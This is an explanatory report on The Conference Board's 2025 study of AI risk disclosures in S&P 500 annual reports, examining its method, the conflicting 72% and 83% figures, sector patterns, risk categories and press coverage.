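# The Conference Board's analysis of AI risk disclosures in S&P 500 annual reports

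## What did The Conference Board study, and how?

*AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500: Reputation, Cybersecurity, and Regulation* is a 2025 report on what companies tell investors about the risks of artificial intelligence. The Conference Board, a business research group, produced it with ESGAUGE, a data firm. They examined the annual reports of companies in the S&P 500, a stock index of about 500 of the largest US public companies, and counted how many named AI as a material risk. The share rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

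The Conference Board, founded in 1916, is a not-for-profit membership organization for businesses. The public knows it mostly for the Consumer Confidence Index, a monthly measure of how US households feel about the economy. ESGAUGE extracts data from company filings on subjects such as executive pay, board practices and shareholder votes. Its clients include corporations, asset managers, law firms and accountants. It also powers TCB Benchmarking, a database that lets companies compare their practices with those of the S&P 500 or their industry, according to The Conference Board's *Enhance Your Corporate Governance Practices*. So the organization that counted the disclosures also serves the kind of company that writes them. This is no reason to distrust the count, but it explains why most of the findings in the summary carried by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025)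 come with a lesson for boards.

Andrew Jones, a principal researcher at The Conference Board's Governance & Sustainability Center, wrote the report. He trained as a historian and worked at the World Bank and the University of Warwick, among other places, before joining in 2022. The Conference Board's *Andrew Jones, PhD* lists his field as sustainability, corporate citizenship and governance, so AI is one of several topics he covers.

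The Conference Board almost certainly released the report on Friday, October 3, 2025. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, wrote that the release was on a Friday, and National Law Review's *AI Adoption Surges Among S&P 500 Companies* (2025) cited that story on Thursday, October 9. The Conference Board's press release, *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025), followed on Monday, October 6.

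### The Risk Factors section

US public companies must file an annual report on Form 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. The form includes audited accounts, a description of the business, and a Risk Factors section (Item 1A), which Jones studied.

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the parts of a filing that are not financial statements, governs the risk factors section. A company must discuss the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky, put each risk under its own heading, and explain how that risk affects the company. The rule discourages including risks that could apply to any business, and a company that includes them anyway must put them at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors". In 2020, the SEC changed the test from "most significant" factors to "material" ones, partly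 to shorten a section that had grown very long.

Under the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a fact is "material" if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. The case is still the reference point, and the SEC's chair cited it in January 2026 when he invited comments on Regulation S-K (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). For events that may never happen, *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) requires weighing the event's probability against its size. An unlikely AI failure can therefore be material if it would do great damage, while a likely but minor one can be immaterial.

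Each company decides for itself which risks are material. The SEC does not approve the list before the company files it, and as far as his account shows, Jones did not test each risk for materiality. He treated a risk's inclusion in Item 1A as the company's statement that the risk is material. The Conference Board's finding that 72% of companies flag AI as a material risk therefore reflects the companies' own classification.

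Companies also have a defensive reason to write these passages. *Key considerations for updating 2025 annual report risk factors*, the law firm White & Case's guide to the 2026 reporting season, says that good risk factors play a crucial role in defending a company against claims of securities fraud. Pomerantz (2026), a law firm that represents investors, explains part of how this works. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 shields a company from fraud suits over its forward-looking statements if it has also given meaningful warnings about what could make results differ. The warnings must be specific, so boilerplate that could appear in almost any company's filing does not qualify. A company that has begun to make promises about AI therefore has a motive to add an AI warning, regardless of how likely its managers think the risk is.

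No SEC rule singled out AI for disclosure when companies wrote the filings in the study. When Steve Odland, The Conference Board's chief executive, asked Jones about this in the organization's podcast *Are Companies Paying Enough Attention to AI Risks?* (November 2025), Jones cited only the general duty to disclose material risks. The SEC's agenda for 2026 pointed toward lighter requirements. According to CHRO Association's *SEC's Proxy Overhaul Comes in Waves* (2026), the agency proposed in May to let companies report earnings twice a year instead of quarterly, and a further proposal to streamline disclosure by the largest companies was due in the fall. If the SEC rewrites Item 105, anyone who extends The Conference Board's series will be comparing filings written under different rules.

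### From filings to percentages

The Conference Board studied the Risk Factors sections of 10-Ks from filing years 2023, 2024 and 2025 (Morrison, 2025, *S&P 500 AI-Related Risk Factor Disclosure*). "Filing year" usually means the year in which a company submits the report, which mostly covers the year before. Most large US companies close their books in December and file by the end of February. If the term has its usual meaning here, companies would have finished most of the 2023 text within three months of ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, making 2023 a very early baseline.

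For 2025, the researchers used filings available through August 15. This includes every company whose financial year ends in December, as well as those whose year ends in June and that file quickly. It leaves out companies such as Apple, whose year ends in late September and which files its 10-K in the autumn.

The study defined AI broadly. According to CFO Brew's *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks on 10-Ks* (2025), the report's definition includes robotics, automation and machine learning as well as large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In the podcast, Jones also listed deep learning, computer vision and predictive analytics, and he agreed when Odland suggested that AI in the study meant whatever each company deemed material. A manufacturer that warns about robots on its production line and a bank that warns about a chatbot misleading customers can therefore both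 count as disclosing an AI risk.

The Conference Board counted a company in a given year's total if its Risk Factors section disclosed at least one material AI risk. One sentence counted as much as four pages, so the count doesn't show whether a company expanded a brief mention into a detailed account or repeated last year's wording unchanged. In the podcast, Jones described the 2023 figure both as the share of companies that "referred to AI at all" in their risk factors and as the share with at least one material AI-related risk disclosure. The first definition would give a higher number, because it would include companies that mention AI only in passing, such as in a list of technologies their competitors use, without describing any harm that AI could do to them.

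Counting only explicit mentions of AI could also miss companies. Jones pointed out that some may cover AI in their general cybersecurity language without naming it.

After the count, the researchers sorted every AI risk disclosure into a broad category and divided those in the 2025 filings further into subcategories. The main categories in the press release are reputational, cybersecurity, and legal and regulatory risk. Intellectual property, privacy and technology adoption are smaller, emerging categories. A company can appear in several categories. The researchers also broke the results down by the 11 sectors of the Global Industry Classification Standard, which index providers use to assign each company to an industry.

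Some of the categories overlap. Privacy is a category of its own, with 13 companies, and also a subcategory of reputational risk, with 24. Failed adoption of AI appears under both reputational risk and technology adoption. Disputes over AI training data fit under intellectual property, but The Conference Board also mentions them among the legal risks. The overlap is reasonable, since a data leak can bring both a fine and bad press, and a company may stress one or the other. But it means that the label depends partly on how a company frames a risk, so two companies that fear the same kind of leak can land in different categories.

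### One risk factor, coded

The retailer Target, for example, disclosed AI risks in its annual report for the first time in March 2025, according to Ragan's *More companies see new risks to reputation from AI*. Target first says that generative AI, which produces text or images, "presents emerging ethical issues", then warns of possible negative effects.

Under the study's method, Target would count as a "no" for 2023 and 2024 and a "yes" for 2025, since March falls before the August cut-off. Its sector would be consumer staples, where the classification standard has placed it since 2023. The passage probably falls under reputational risk. The Conference Board has not published its label for the passage, but its companion study of European companies, *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026), treats scrutiny of AI's ethical and social effects as a source of reputational harm. If the passage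 also discussed new laws or stolen data, Target could appear under legal or cybersecurity risk as well.

The subcategory is harder to assign. "Ethical issues" might mean bias, a customer-facing tool that gives offensive answers, or the use of other people's work to train a model. The scheme apparently allowed for such cases, since Pomerantz notes that The Conference Board found 11 companies that cited reputational risk from AI in broad terms without detailing the causes. A reader has to judge whether a phrase like Target's belongs in that group or a more specific one, and the category figures are made up of a few hundred such judgments.

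### What the public documents leave open

Research that turns text into numbers usually describes its method in enough detail for others to repeat it. The press release, the Harvard forum's summary and Jones's podcast interview do not give the search terms, the rule for separating an AI risk from a mention of AI, or whether people or software read the filings. They also do not report any check of how often two people labeling the same passages independently agree. The European study has a short method section covering the list of categories, ESGAUGE's role and the date of the data, but it also omits the search terms and coding rules.

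*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), an academic study of the same kind of filing, was more open about its method. It came with a free web tool that lets anyone extract and analyze keyword-based disclosures from SEC filings. Its date, August 2025, also casts some doubt on Jones's remark on the podcast that no one else had really done this kind of work. By November 2024, Deloitte and the University of Southern California had been analyzing the risk factors of S&P 500 companies for four years, and an account of that work published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance already had AI in its title, *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* (2024).

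The missing rules probably matter little for the direction of the trend. A sloppy rule applied the same way to all three years would shift every year's figure, but it is hard to see how it alone could create a rise from 12% to 72%. The figure for any one year is less certain. If "machine learning" or "automation" alone was enough to count a company, 12% looks low for 2023, because both terms were in common business use long before ChatGPT. If the search focused on "artificial intelligence" and "generative AI", part of the later rise could reflect companies that adopted a new name for software they already had. The category figures are the least certain, because they depend on the kind of judgment calls that a check between coders is meant to test.

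It is also unclear from public accounts of the study whether The Conference Board followed the 2025 members of the S&P 500 back to 2023 or used each year's own list. The two samples would differ because the index changes every year as companies merge, shrink or grow into it.

It is also unclear which companies the percentages cover. Jones spoke on the podcast of "all S&P 500 firms", but Journal of Accountancy's *Reputation, security, compliance* (2025) gives 72% of "reporting companies", which suggests that the base was only those that had filed by August 15. The base affects both how many companies the 72% represents and how it compares with the 83% that The Conference Board published in April 2026, from data as of December 2025.

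## How many companies report an AI risk, and in which sectors?

The share of S&P 500 companies that disclosed at least one material AI risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 58% in 2024 and 72% in 2025, according to *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* (Vien, 2025). The 2025 figure covers only 10-Ks filed by August 15. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), an April 22 press release for a later report on corporate boards, put the 2025 share at 83%, using data as of December 2025.

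Most of the rise in the share of S&P 500 companies reporting an AI risk happened between 2023 and 2024, when it went from 12% (about 60 companies) to 58% (about 290). In 2025 it rose another 14 points to 72% (about 360) or 25 points to 83% (about 415), depending on which figure one uses.

### The jump between 2023 and 2024

Two other counts were close to the 2024 figure. The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte and the University of Southern California searched the risk factors of 434 S&P 500 companies that filed between November 8, 2023 and April 23, 2024. They reported on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that they found an AI risk in 273 of them, or 63%. Arize AI, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, looked at the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Ma (2024) reported in Fortune that Arize AI found 281 companies, or 56%, citing AI as a risk,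 up from 49 the year before. The earlier number is about 10% of the list, which makes The Conference Board's 12% for 2023 look less odd.

Jones attributes the rise to adoption, telling Cybersecurity Dive that large companies now have AI in core systems such as product design, logistics, credit modeling and customer interfaces. Adoption is surely part of the reason, but nearly half the index added an AI risk in a single year, and big companies rarely rebuild their core systems that fast. Companies can also warn about AI without using it. In the Deloitte and USC count, AI came up most often in cybersecurity risk factors, where companies often described the AI tools available to hackers.

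Timing probably explains more of the jump. The 2024 filings were the first that most companies wrote after a full year of public attention to ChatGPT. Many companies were also about to file in February 2024, when SEC chair Gary Gensler said in a speech at Yale Law School that investors benefit when companies tailor their AI disclosures to their own business.

### Why 2025 has two figures

The Conference Board did not explain in its April release why the figure had changed from 72% to 83%. The most likely reason is that the August count treated companies that had not yet filed as having no AI risk to report. This is an inference, but the arithmetic supports it.

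If both percentages are shares of all 500 companies, 360 had disclosed an AI risk by mid-August and 415 had by December. The additional 55 could all be companies that filed after August 15. If these late filers were as likely as the others to name AI, about 66 of them would account for the increase, since 83% of 66 is 55. The disclosure rate among companies that had filed would then have been 83% in both August and December.

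A total of 66 late filers seems plausible. A large company has 60 days after its financial year ends to file its 10-K, so the late filers are mostly those whose year ends between late June and October. Besides Apple, they include Cisco, Costco, Disney, Visa and Deere. Audit Analytics, a data firm, found that 76% of "large accelerated filers", the SEC's class for companies with the most valuable publicly held shares, close their books around the end of December. If the same share applies to the S&P 500, about 120 companies have some other year-end. To reach 66, a little over half of those year-ends would have to fall between late June and October, and June is the most common year-end after December. But the data are from around 2014 and cover many companies outside the index, so this is only a rough check.

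The 72% may instead refer only to companies that had already filed, as Journal of Accountancy suggests with its phrase "reporting companies". In that case, late filers could not have raised the total to 415 by December. If N companies had filed by August 15 and every late filer disclosed an AI risk, the total would be 0.72N + (500 − N), which reaches 415 only if N is about 303 or less. But companies with December year-ends, which file by early March, should alone number around 380. If 434 companies had filed by mid-August, the December share could not have exceeded 76%.

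The Conference Board found that 24 companies named intellectual property as an AI risk, which press coverage put at just under 5% of the index. That percentage also fits a base of 500 companies, since 24 is 4.8% of 500 but 5.5% of 434.

A change in the coding rules could also have raised the figure. The April release uses the phrase "disclosing AI as a risk", without the word "material", which might mean a looser test. However, it repeats the 12% for 2023, which a looser test applied to all the years should also have raised. Jones also still calls AI a "material risk" in the same release. Changes in index membership are too small to matter much, because only a handful of companies join or leave the S&P 500 in a typical four months.

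Further support comes from a study by the Autonomy Institute, a British research organization. In *Their capital at risk*, Greaves (2025) compared the Risk Factors sections of every S&P 500 company's two most recent 10-Ks as of May 1, 2025, sentence by sentence, then used a language model to identify substantive changes concerning AI. Intel, for example, changed its statement that attackers "may leverage" AI to develop hacking tools to say that they "are leveraging" it. Greaves found that 380 companies, or 76%, had added or expanded AI risk language.

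Unlike The Conference Board's count, Greaves's excludes companies that repeated last year's AI warning word for word. The number of companies with any AI risk language in May 2025 should therefore have been higher than 380, which is consistent with a true rate of 83% but hard to reconcile with 72%. Late filers weren't a problem for Greaves, who used each company's latest report, even if it dated from the previous autumn. The comparison isn't exact, since a language model may classify AI risks differently from The Conference Board's coders.

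The choice of denominator can change the percentage considerably. *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures*, published by the accounting firm EY in October 2025, covers the Fortune 100, the top of the Fortune 500 list, but includes only the 80 companies that had filed both a 10-K and a proxy statement (the document sent to shareholders before the annual meeting) by July 31. Of those 80, 71 companies (89%) included AI as a risk factor, up from 69% in 2024. If EY had divided by 100 instead, it would have reported 71%, almost the same as The Conference Board's August figure.

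The better figure for 2025 is 83%, although most of the press repeated 72%. Using 83% also makes the slowdown after 2024 smaller. Some of the sharper slowdown implied by a rise from 58% to 72% comes from comparing what was probably a full year of filings for 2024 with part of a year for 2025.

### Which sectors rose most

The Conference Board named financials, health care and industrials as the sectors with the sharpest rise in AI risk disclosures. Journal of Accountancy adds a 2025 count for information technology. All the 2025 sector counts run only through August 15.

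| Sector | Companies, 2023 | Companies, 2025 | Increase | Multiple | Approximate share of sector, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financials | 14 | 63 | 49 | 4.5 | 86% |
| Health care | 5 | 47 | 42 | 9.4 | 78% |
| Industrials | 8 | 48 | 40 | 6.0 | 62% |
| Information technology | not published | 48 | – | – | 70% |

The shares in the last column are estimates. The percentages in Greaves imply that the index had about 73 financial and 69 IT companies. It also had roughly 60 companies in health care and 78 in industrials.

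Financials had the largest increase in the number of companies reporting an AI risk, and the highest share of companies reporting one in 2025. Health care grew by the largest multiple, 9.4, but from only five companies in 2023. If the researchers had found one more that year, the multiple would be 7.8. Industrials had as many companies reporting an AI risk as IT and one more than health care, but the lowest share of the four sectors because the sector is so large. More than a third of industrial companies had reported no AI risk by mid-August or had not yet filed.

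Raw counts also obscure how common disclosure is in small sectors. Ho's *Majority of Large Companies Say They Have Material AI Risks, Report Says* gives the sector results of the Deloitte and USC study for the 2024 season. Communication services, which includes media and telecom companies, had the highest share, with 14 of 15 companies naming an AI risk, but it has too few companies to lead a ranking by count. IT followed with 37 of 45, then financials with 56 of 70. Energy was last, with 9 of 23.

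The IT figure in the table is probably too low. It would be strange if companies that build AI were less likely to report a risk from it than hospitals and drug makers. Many technology companies have unusual financial years, so a study with fixed filing dates can miss their reports. Deloitte and USC included only companies that had filed four annual reports between November 2020 and late April 2024, which left 45 IT companies and 70 financial ones, although the two sectors are of similar size. Greaves used each company's latest report, whenever it came out, and found that 96% of IT companies, or about 66, had added or expanded AI risk language, compared with The Conference Board's 48. Late filing would account for most of the difference.

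### The study's reasons for the sector pattern

The Conference Board gives a reason for each of the four sectors. Financial and health care companies hold sensitive data and must make fair decisions, which exposes them to regulators and public criticism. Industrial companies are expanding their use of automation and robotics. IT companies are at the center of AI development. Vien also lists consumer discretionary companies, such as carmakers, hotels and most retailers, among the "frontline adopter" industries most likely to disclose, but gives no count for them.

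These are sensible reasons for a sector to have an AI risk, but they don't explain when it started to report one. Factories had robots and banks had credit-scoring models long before 2023, and the study's definition of AI is broad enough to include both, yet only 8 industrial and 14 financial companies disclosed an AI risk that year. The reason that financials and health care share also doesn't fit the 2023 figures well, because about 19% of financial companies disclosed an AI risk but only about 8% of health care companies did, slightly below the rate for industrials.

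Greaves found that more than half of the companies in each of the 11 sectors had added or expanded AI risk language within a year. Even in energy, the sector with the lowest share, companies that had previously said little about AI were adding warnings. The change therefore seems to have come mostly from something all the sectors shared, such as the arrival of generative AI, attention from the SEC, or the example of other companies' filings.

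### Mentions, warnings and separate risk factors

A company can mention AI in its 10-K without calling it a risk, for instance when describing a new product. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), a membership body for US audit firms, used ESGAUGE data to count the S&P 500 companies that mentioned AI anywhere in the filing. It found 448, or 90%, in the latest 10-Ks available in June 2025, up from 359 in the previous year's filings. The biggest increase was in the Risk Factors section.

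Comparing these numbers with The Conference Board's shows that a growing share of the companies that mention AI also disclose a risk from it. In the 2024 filings, 359 companies mentioned AI and about 290 disclosed a risk, so around 70 mentioned it without a warning. A year later, 448 mentioned it and about 415 disclosed a risk, leaving around 30 without a warning. The two counts treat late filers differently, so these numbers are approximate, but the gap has clearly narrowed.

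Fewer companies give AI a risk factor of its own. EY found that 36% of its Fortune 100 companies did so in 2025, up from 14% in 2024. The rest of the 89% that mentioned AI in their risk factors did so under another topic, such as cybersecurity or competition. Deloitte and USC found separate AI risk factors at just over 15% of their companies in the 2024 season. A separate risk factor doesn't guarantee useful detail, but the company has to explain the risk under its own heading, which takes more work than adding "including AI" to a list of threats. The share of companies with a separate AI risk factor was growing faster than the share that mentioned AI risk at all.

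No one seems to have published a full count of AI risk disclosures in the 10-Ks filed in 2026 yet. *What Fortune 100 Companies Actually Say About AI* (2026), from the small analysis site Strategically AI, is the closest available. It examined the latest filings of 94 Fortune 100 companies on February 24, 2026. Nearly all of them mentioned AI, and most presented it as a risk rather than an opportunity. But the filings date from early 2025 to February 2026, so they span two filing seasons and cannot extend The Conference Board's series by a year. Only about 85 companies in the S&P 500 had not disclosed an AI risk by December 2025, so the number in that series also has little room left to grow.

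## Which AI risks do the companies name?

S&P 500 companies disclose damage to reputation more often than any other AI risk. In 2025, 191 of them (38%) disclosed a reputational risk from AI, nearly twice as many as the 99 (20%) that disclosed a cybersecurity risk. Legal or regulatory risks were disclosed by 63 companies, about one in eight. Ragan, which quotes the full report, gives totals for all three years.

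| Category | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Share of S&P 500, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputational | 31 | 141 | 191 | 38% |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | 101 | 99 | 20% |
| Legal and regulatory | 15 | 57 | 63 | 13% |
| All other categories | 8 | 18 | 55 | – |
| Total | 69 | 317 | 408 | – |

The "all other" row is the total minus the three rows above it. For 2025, The Conference Board's October press release breaks down 45 of the 55 into intellectual property (24 companies), privacy (13) and technology adoption (8). The other 10 probably belong under "adverse consequences and other", a category in the European study. The percentages are shares of all 500 companies.

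The total rose by 91 between 2024 and 2025, the second year of growth. Reputational risk accounted for 50 of the increase, and the small categories, which hardly any company had raised before, accounted for 37. Legal risk rose by only 6, and cybersecurity fell by 2.

### Reputation

The largest group in the reputational category, 45 companies, warns about implementation and adoption. They say their AI projects may fall short of what they promised, fit badly with existing systems or look ineffective. On The Conference Board's podcast, Jones said that people tend to connect AI and reputation with privacy, bias or made-up answers, but that overpromised and failed deployments came up most. Such a warning is clearly useful to a company that has told investors AI will cut its costs. The risk is also the most familiar of the AI risks, since big software projects were disappointing their buyers long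 before ChatGPT.

Another 42 companies warn that customer-facing AI could give wrong or inappropriate answers or break down. A further 24 cite the mishandling of personal data. The Pomerantz Monitor (2026) noted that 11 others gave no cause.

These groups cover 122 of the 191 companies if no company is in more than one. The others cite causes such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), competitive threats, and bias and fairness, according to Fortune (2025). The Conference Board calls implementation, consumer-facing AI and privacy the leading sources of reputational risk, so probably fewer than 24 companies cite bias. That is a small number for a problem that is prominent in public debate about AI and had already led to lawsuits over hiring tools.

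Brian Campbell, who leads the center where Jones works, called reputational risk "the most immediate and visible threat from AI adoption" in the press release. The count can't support "most immediate", because it measures how many companies mention a risk, not how soon they expect it or how much it would cost them. The report also argues that AI errors often cause damage faster than ordinary operational failures because they spread in public. This is plausible, but risk factors are weak evidence for it because they describe what might happen.

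### Cybersecurity

Companies describe two cybersecurity problems. Attackers can use AI to launch more and better attacks, and a company's own AI tools can give attackers new ways in. Jones's example of the second problem is prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into material that an AI system reads, so that the system acts on them.

The largest group, 40 companies, warns that AI amplifies cyberattacks. Another 18 cite risks from vendors such as cloud providers and software suppliers, which a company can face even if it builds no AI itself. Seventeen cite data breaches and unauthorized access. The Journal of Accountancy also lists ransomware and malware.

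Jones said that the cybersecurity category covers only statements about AI specifically, so Fortune exaggerates a little when it describes the 40 companies as having simply named cybersecurity in general as a risk. But he also said that most of these disclosures are general statements about AI making attacks larger, faster and less predictable. Almost any company with a computer network could write the same thing, so the biggest group may also be the least informative.

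The fall from 101 companies to 99 is probably not a real decline. The 2025 count stops on August 15, and if about 66 companies filed later and named AI cyber risks at the same rate as the rest, the full-year figure would be about 114. Since the 2024 filing season, companies have also had to use a separate part of the 10-K, Item 1C, to describe how they manage cyber threats. Jones studied only Item 1A, so he would have missed any discussion of AI that companies put in Item 1C instead.

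### Law and the smaller categories

Of the 63 companies that warn of legal risks from AI, 41 say that changing and fragmented regulation makes it hard to plan their use of the technology. They often mention the EU AI Act, which sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk and allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for some violations. The US has no comprehensive federal AI law, and Jones named Colorado, California and Texas as states with ambitious rules.

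Another 12 companies focus on the cost of compliance and the threat of enforcement. Six raise questions that involve several areas of law, such as who is liable when an autonomous AI system causes harm.

The number of companies disclosing AI risks in the legal category rose from 15 in 2023 to 57 in 2024, then barely changed. Jones said on the podcast that few companies disclosed regulatory risks from AI "a year or two ago", but two years is closer. Most companies wrote their 2024 filings before the EU AI Act entered into force that August, so they were warning about rules that did not yet bind them.

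The 24 companies that cite intellectual property mention copyright disputes, stolen trade secrets and the use of other people's data to train models. The 13 that cite privacy are concerned about exposure under data protection laws, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the US health privacy law HIPAA and California's consumer privacy acts. The 8 that cite technology adoption warn that expensive new platforms may not scale or pay off.

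Jones found almost no companies that disclosed a risk from AI's effects on their workforce, and none that discussed AI's energy and water use. Ragan adds that the filings did not yet mention agentic AI, meaning systems that act with little human supervision. Most of the 2025 filings date from early that year, so companies may have begun to mention it soon afterward. In The Conference Board's *AI Is Scaling Fast* (May 2026), Jones described agentic AI as a serious concern for the people who oversee AI in companies.

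### Why reputation comes first

Reputational harm is a consequence, while most of the other categories describe causes. Target's filing includes both in one sentence, warning that its reputation and competitive position could suffer if its use of generative AI turns out to be controversial, inaccurate or ineffective. A coder could file this under reputation because of the harm, under technology adoption because the AI might be ineffective, or under a category for inaccurate outputs if the scheme had one.

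The Conference Board's European study illustrates privacy risk with the case of a photo app company. In 2021, US regulators alleged that the company had misled users about its facial recognition feature and what it did with their pictures. The company had to delete the models and algorithms it had built from those pictures. It therefore faced a legal problem and lost a product because of a privacy failure, which probably also hurt its reputation.

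If the researchers had classified the three leading reputational groups by cause, reputation would drop from 191 companies to about 80 and cybersecurity would come first with 99, assuming that the groups don't overlap. The 45 companies worried about failed projects would join the 8 under technology adoption, for up to 53. The 24 worried about personal data would join the 13 under privacy, for up to 37. The 42 with customer-facing AI would form their own category. Classifying bias and hallucinations the same way might shrink the reputational category to little more than the 11 companies that gave no cause.

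When Steve Odland suggested in the May 2026 podcast that reputation overlays all the other AI risks, Jones agreed, saying that a cyberattack is also a huge reputational challenge. By that logic, most of the 99 companies counted under cybersecurity could also count under reputation. Either scheme is valid, but reputation's rank as the top AI risk depends partly on how The Conference Board sorts its data. The academic study *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, which used different categories, found that legal and competitive risks were the most common.

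Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2025) write in *What Corporate America Fears About AI* that the risks companies choose to highlight are more revealing than the surge in disclosures, which can look like legal caution. They are right that a reader can learn more from the text of a filing than from the fact that it mentions AI. But the category totals are less direct evidence than the text, because they depend on how someone else labelled the companies' words.

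### How many labels does each company get?

The 408 labels in 2025 belong to about 360 companies, or 1.13 labels per company. The ratio was similar in 2024 (317 labels for 290 companies, or 1.09) and in 2023 (69 for 60, or 1.15). If every company has at least one label, at most 48 of the 360 can have two or more.

At most 27 companies in The Conference Board's data for 2024 could have been assigned more than one risk category. That is surprisingly few, because risk factors are long and a company that discusses AI at all has reason to mention hackers, regulators and customers in the same passage. Deloitte and the University of Southern California, writing on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reported that 20% of the 434 S&P 500 companies they reviewed for 2024, or about 87, disclosed three or more AI-related risks. For both counts to be complete, at least 60 of those 87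 companies would have had to name three or more risks that all fell into a single category.

More likely, the researchers usually gave each company one label, for the main theme of its AI disclosure. The published subcategory counts are also consistent with this, since they never add up to more than the category total. They might well do so if a company could appear in several subcategories.

On this reading, the 20% for cybersecurity is the share of companies whose AI disclosure is mainly about cybersecurity. The other 80% would include many that mention AI-assisted attacks in passing, as well as those that disclose no AI risk. This reading would also explain why Deloitte and USC found AI more often in cybersecurity risk factors than anywhere else, while The Conference Board found it linked to reputation.

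This is an inference, and public descriptions of the study suggest otherwise. Journal of Accountancy says that 20% of companies reported "at least one" cybersecurity risk, and Jones said that about 20% "said something" about what AI means for cybersecurity. Taken literally, both mean that any mention was enough. The count of 360 companies is also approximate, because The Conference Board published only a percentage, but rounding can change it by only two or three, too few to matter.

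### Two rankings with cybersecurity first

The Conference Board's *From Principles to Practice*, published in April 2026, draws on a survey of 130 leaders in corporate governance, sustainability and citizenship, mostly at large US companies. According to its April press release, 58% named cybersecurity and data breaches as the AI-related risk most significant to their company, followed by privacy and data protection (33%), operational and implementation risk (28%) and legal liability (27%). These shares add up to 146%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one.

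With 130 respondents, the margin of error is about eight points even if the sample was random. An error of that size would not change cybersecurity's first place, but it could change the order of the next three.

Reputation does not appear in the survey's published results. Perhaps the survey did not offer it as an answer, possibly because its designers saw reputational harm as a result of the other risks. In that case the survey leaves out the filings' largest category rather than contradicting them. It still undercuts Campbell's claim about the most immediate threat, because Jones said that the survey asked executives to rank the most immediate risks to their company, and they chose cybersecurity.

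Morrison (2026), in *AI Governance*, reports that jobs and the environment ranked much lower than the leading risks in both the survey and the filings. Yet 75% of the surveyed executives expected AI to disrupt employment on a large scale within three years, and more than half expected its environmental footprint to become a major business and policy concern. They seem to regard these as problems more for society than for their own companies. The risk factors in a 10-K cover only harm to the company and its investors, which helps explain why they omit such large expected effects.

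The other ranking comes from The Conference Board's February 2026 study of the S&P Europe 350, an index of large European companies. It found that these companies most often present AI as something that multiplies cyber threats, and some extend the danger to factories and logistics. The study describes reputation as a "transmission channel" through which a biased output or a privacy failure leads to lost customers and closer scrutiny. In US filings, it describes reputation as an "umbrella category" for many kinds of visible failure. The Conference Board's comparison therefore supports the idea that part of the difference between the rankings comes from how companies, or coders, categorize the same worry.

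Part of the difference between the European and US results may be real, because European rules push companies to describe their technology and supplier risks in more detail. One example is the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025. The European data also run to January 2026, five months later than the US data. The same organization produced both studies with the same data firm, so the European study is not an independent check on the method.

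A company's filing can differ from its executives' answers for good reasons. Large companies already had lengthy cybersecurity risk factors before generative AI arrived, so a lawyer updating one may need to add only a few words, or none. They had no similar paragraph about chatbots that insult customers, so that risk is more likely to get new text that someone coding the filings will notice. Companies must also explain how each risk affects them, which encourages lawyers to name brand damage as the final consequence.

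Lawyers also usually draft risk factors with future lawsuits in mind, while the survey went to governance and sustainability leaders. They answered about a year after most companies had filed. Jones said in May 2026 that recent developments in the most advanced AI models had put cybersecurity at the top of many people's minds. If the timing explains much of the gap, cybersecurity should narrow reputation's lead in the 10-Ks filed in 2026.

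## How was the study received, and does disclosure track real harm?

Most of the press led with the jump to 72% without questioning it. CFO Brew ran a short summary, which Fortune republished under a headline that called the figure "whopping". The Journal of Accountancy was a little more careful, noting that the sixfold increase reflects the general growth of AI as much as its risks. None of them asked how the researchers decided which passages counted as an AI risk.

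Cybersecurity Dive wrote that companies flag "their use of" AI as a material risk, but the researchers also counted companies that warned only about hackers using AI. Jenkins's *Risk Factors* (2025), a post on a blog for securities lawyers, repeated the phrase. *AI adoption surges among S&P 500 companies but so do the risks* (2025), published by the law firm Jackson Lewis in Workplace Privacy Report, also took its account of the study from Cybersecurity Dive.

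Two publications made clearer mistakes. Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, wrote that the share was "up nearly 12 percent" since 2023, but it had risen by 60 percentage points, as the same article shows further down. Lee and colleagues, of the law firm Jones Walker, credited the research to The Conference Board and Harvard Law School, which gives the study academic backing it doesn't have. Harvard's corporate governance forum had only republished a summary. The National Law Review then republished their post, including the error.

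### Why companies added the warnings

Jones attributes the increase mainly to AI adoption, but he also takes it as a sign that boards and executives expect closer scrutiny from investors and regulators.

Many filings that mention AI risks show little sign that the company has adopted AI. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, by four researchers at Maastricht University, found that 26% of companies filing 10-Ks for 2024 mentioned AI in their Risk Factors section but not in the section describing their business. Only 7% did the reverse. A company that leaves AI out of its business description may still use it in its back office, but AI is probably not central to its business.

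Lee and colleagues say that lawyers draft these passages defensively and that companies often benchmark their wording against their peers'. The disclosures therefore don't necessarily show which risks a company considers most serious, though they do show which themes it thinks worth addressing. Some of the wording is certainly standard. *The Most Common AI “Risk Factor” Categories*, a guide from the law firm Cooley, includes a sample risk factor about new AI rules that may impose "additional compliance burdens". The Maastricht researchers quote a filing by Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies that uses the same three words about the EU AI Act.

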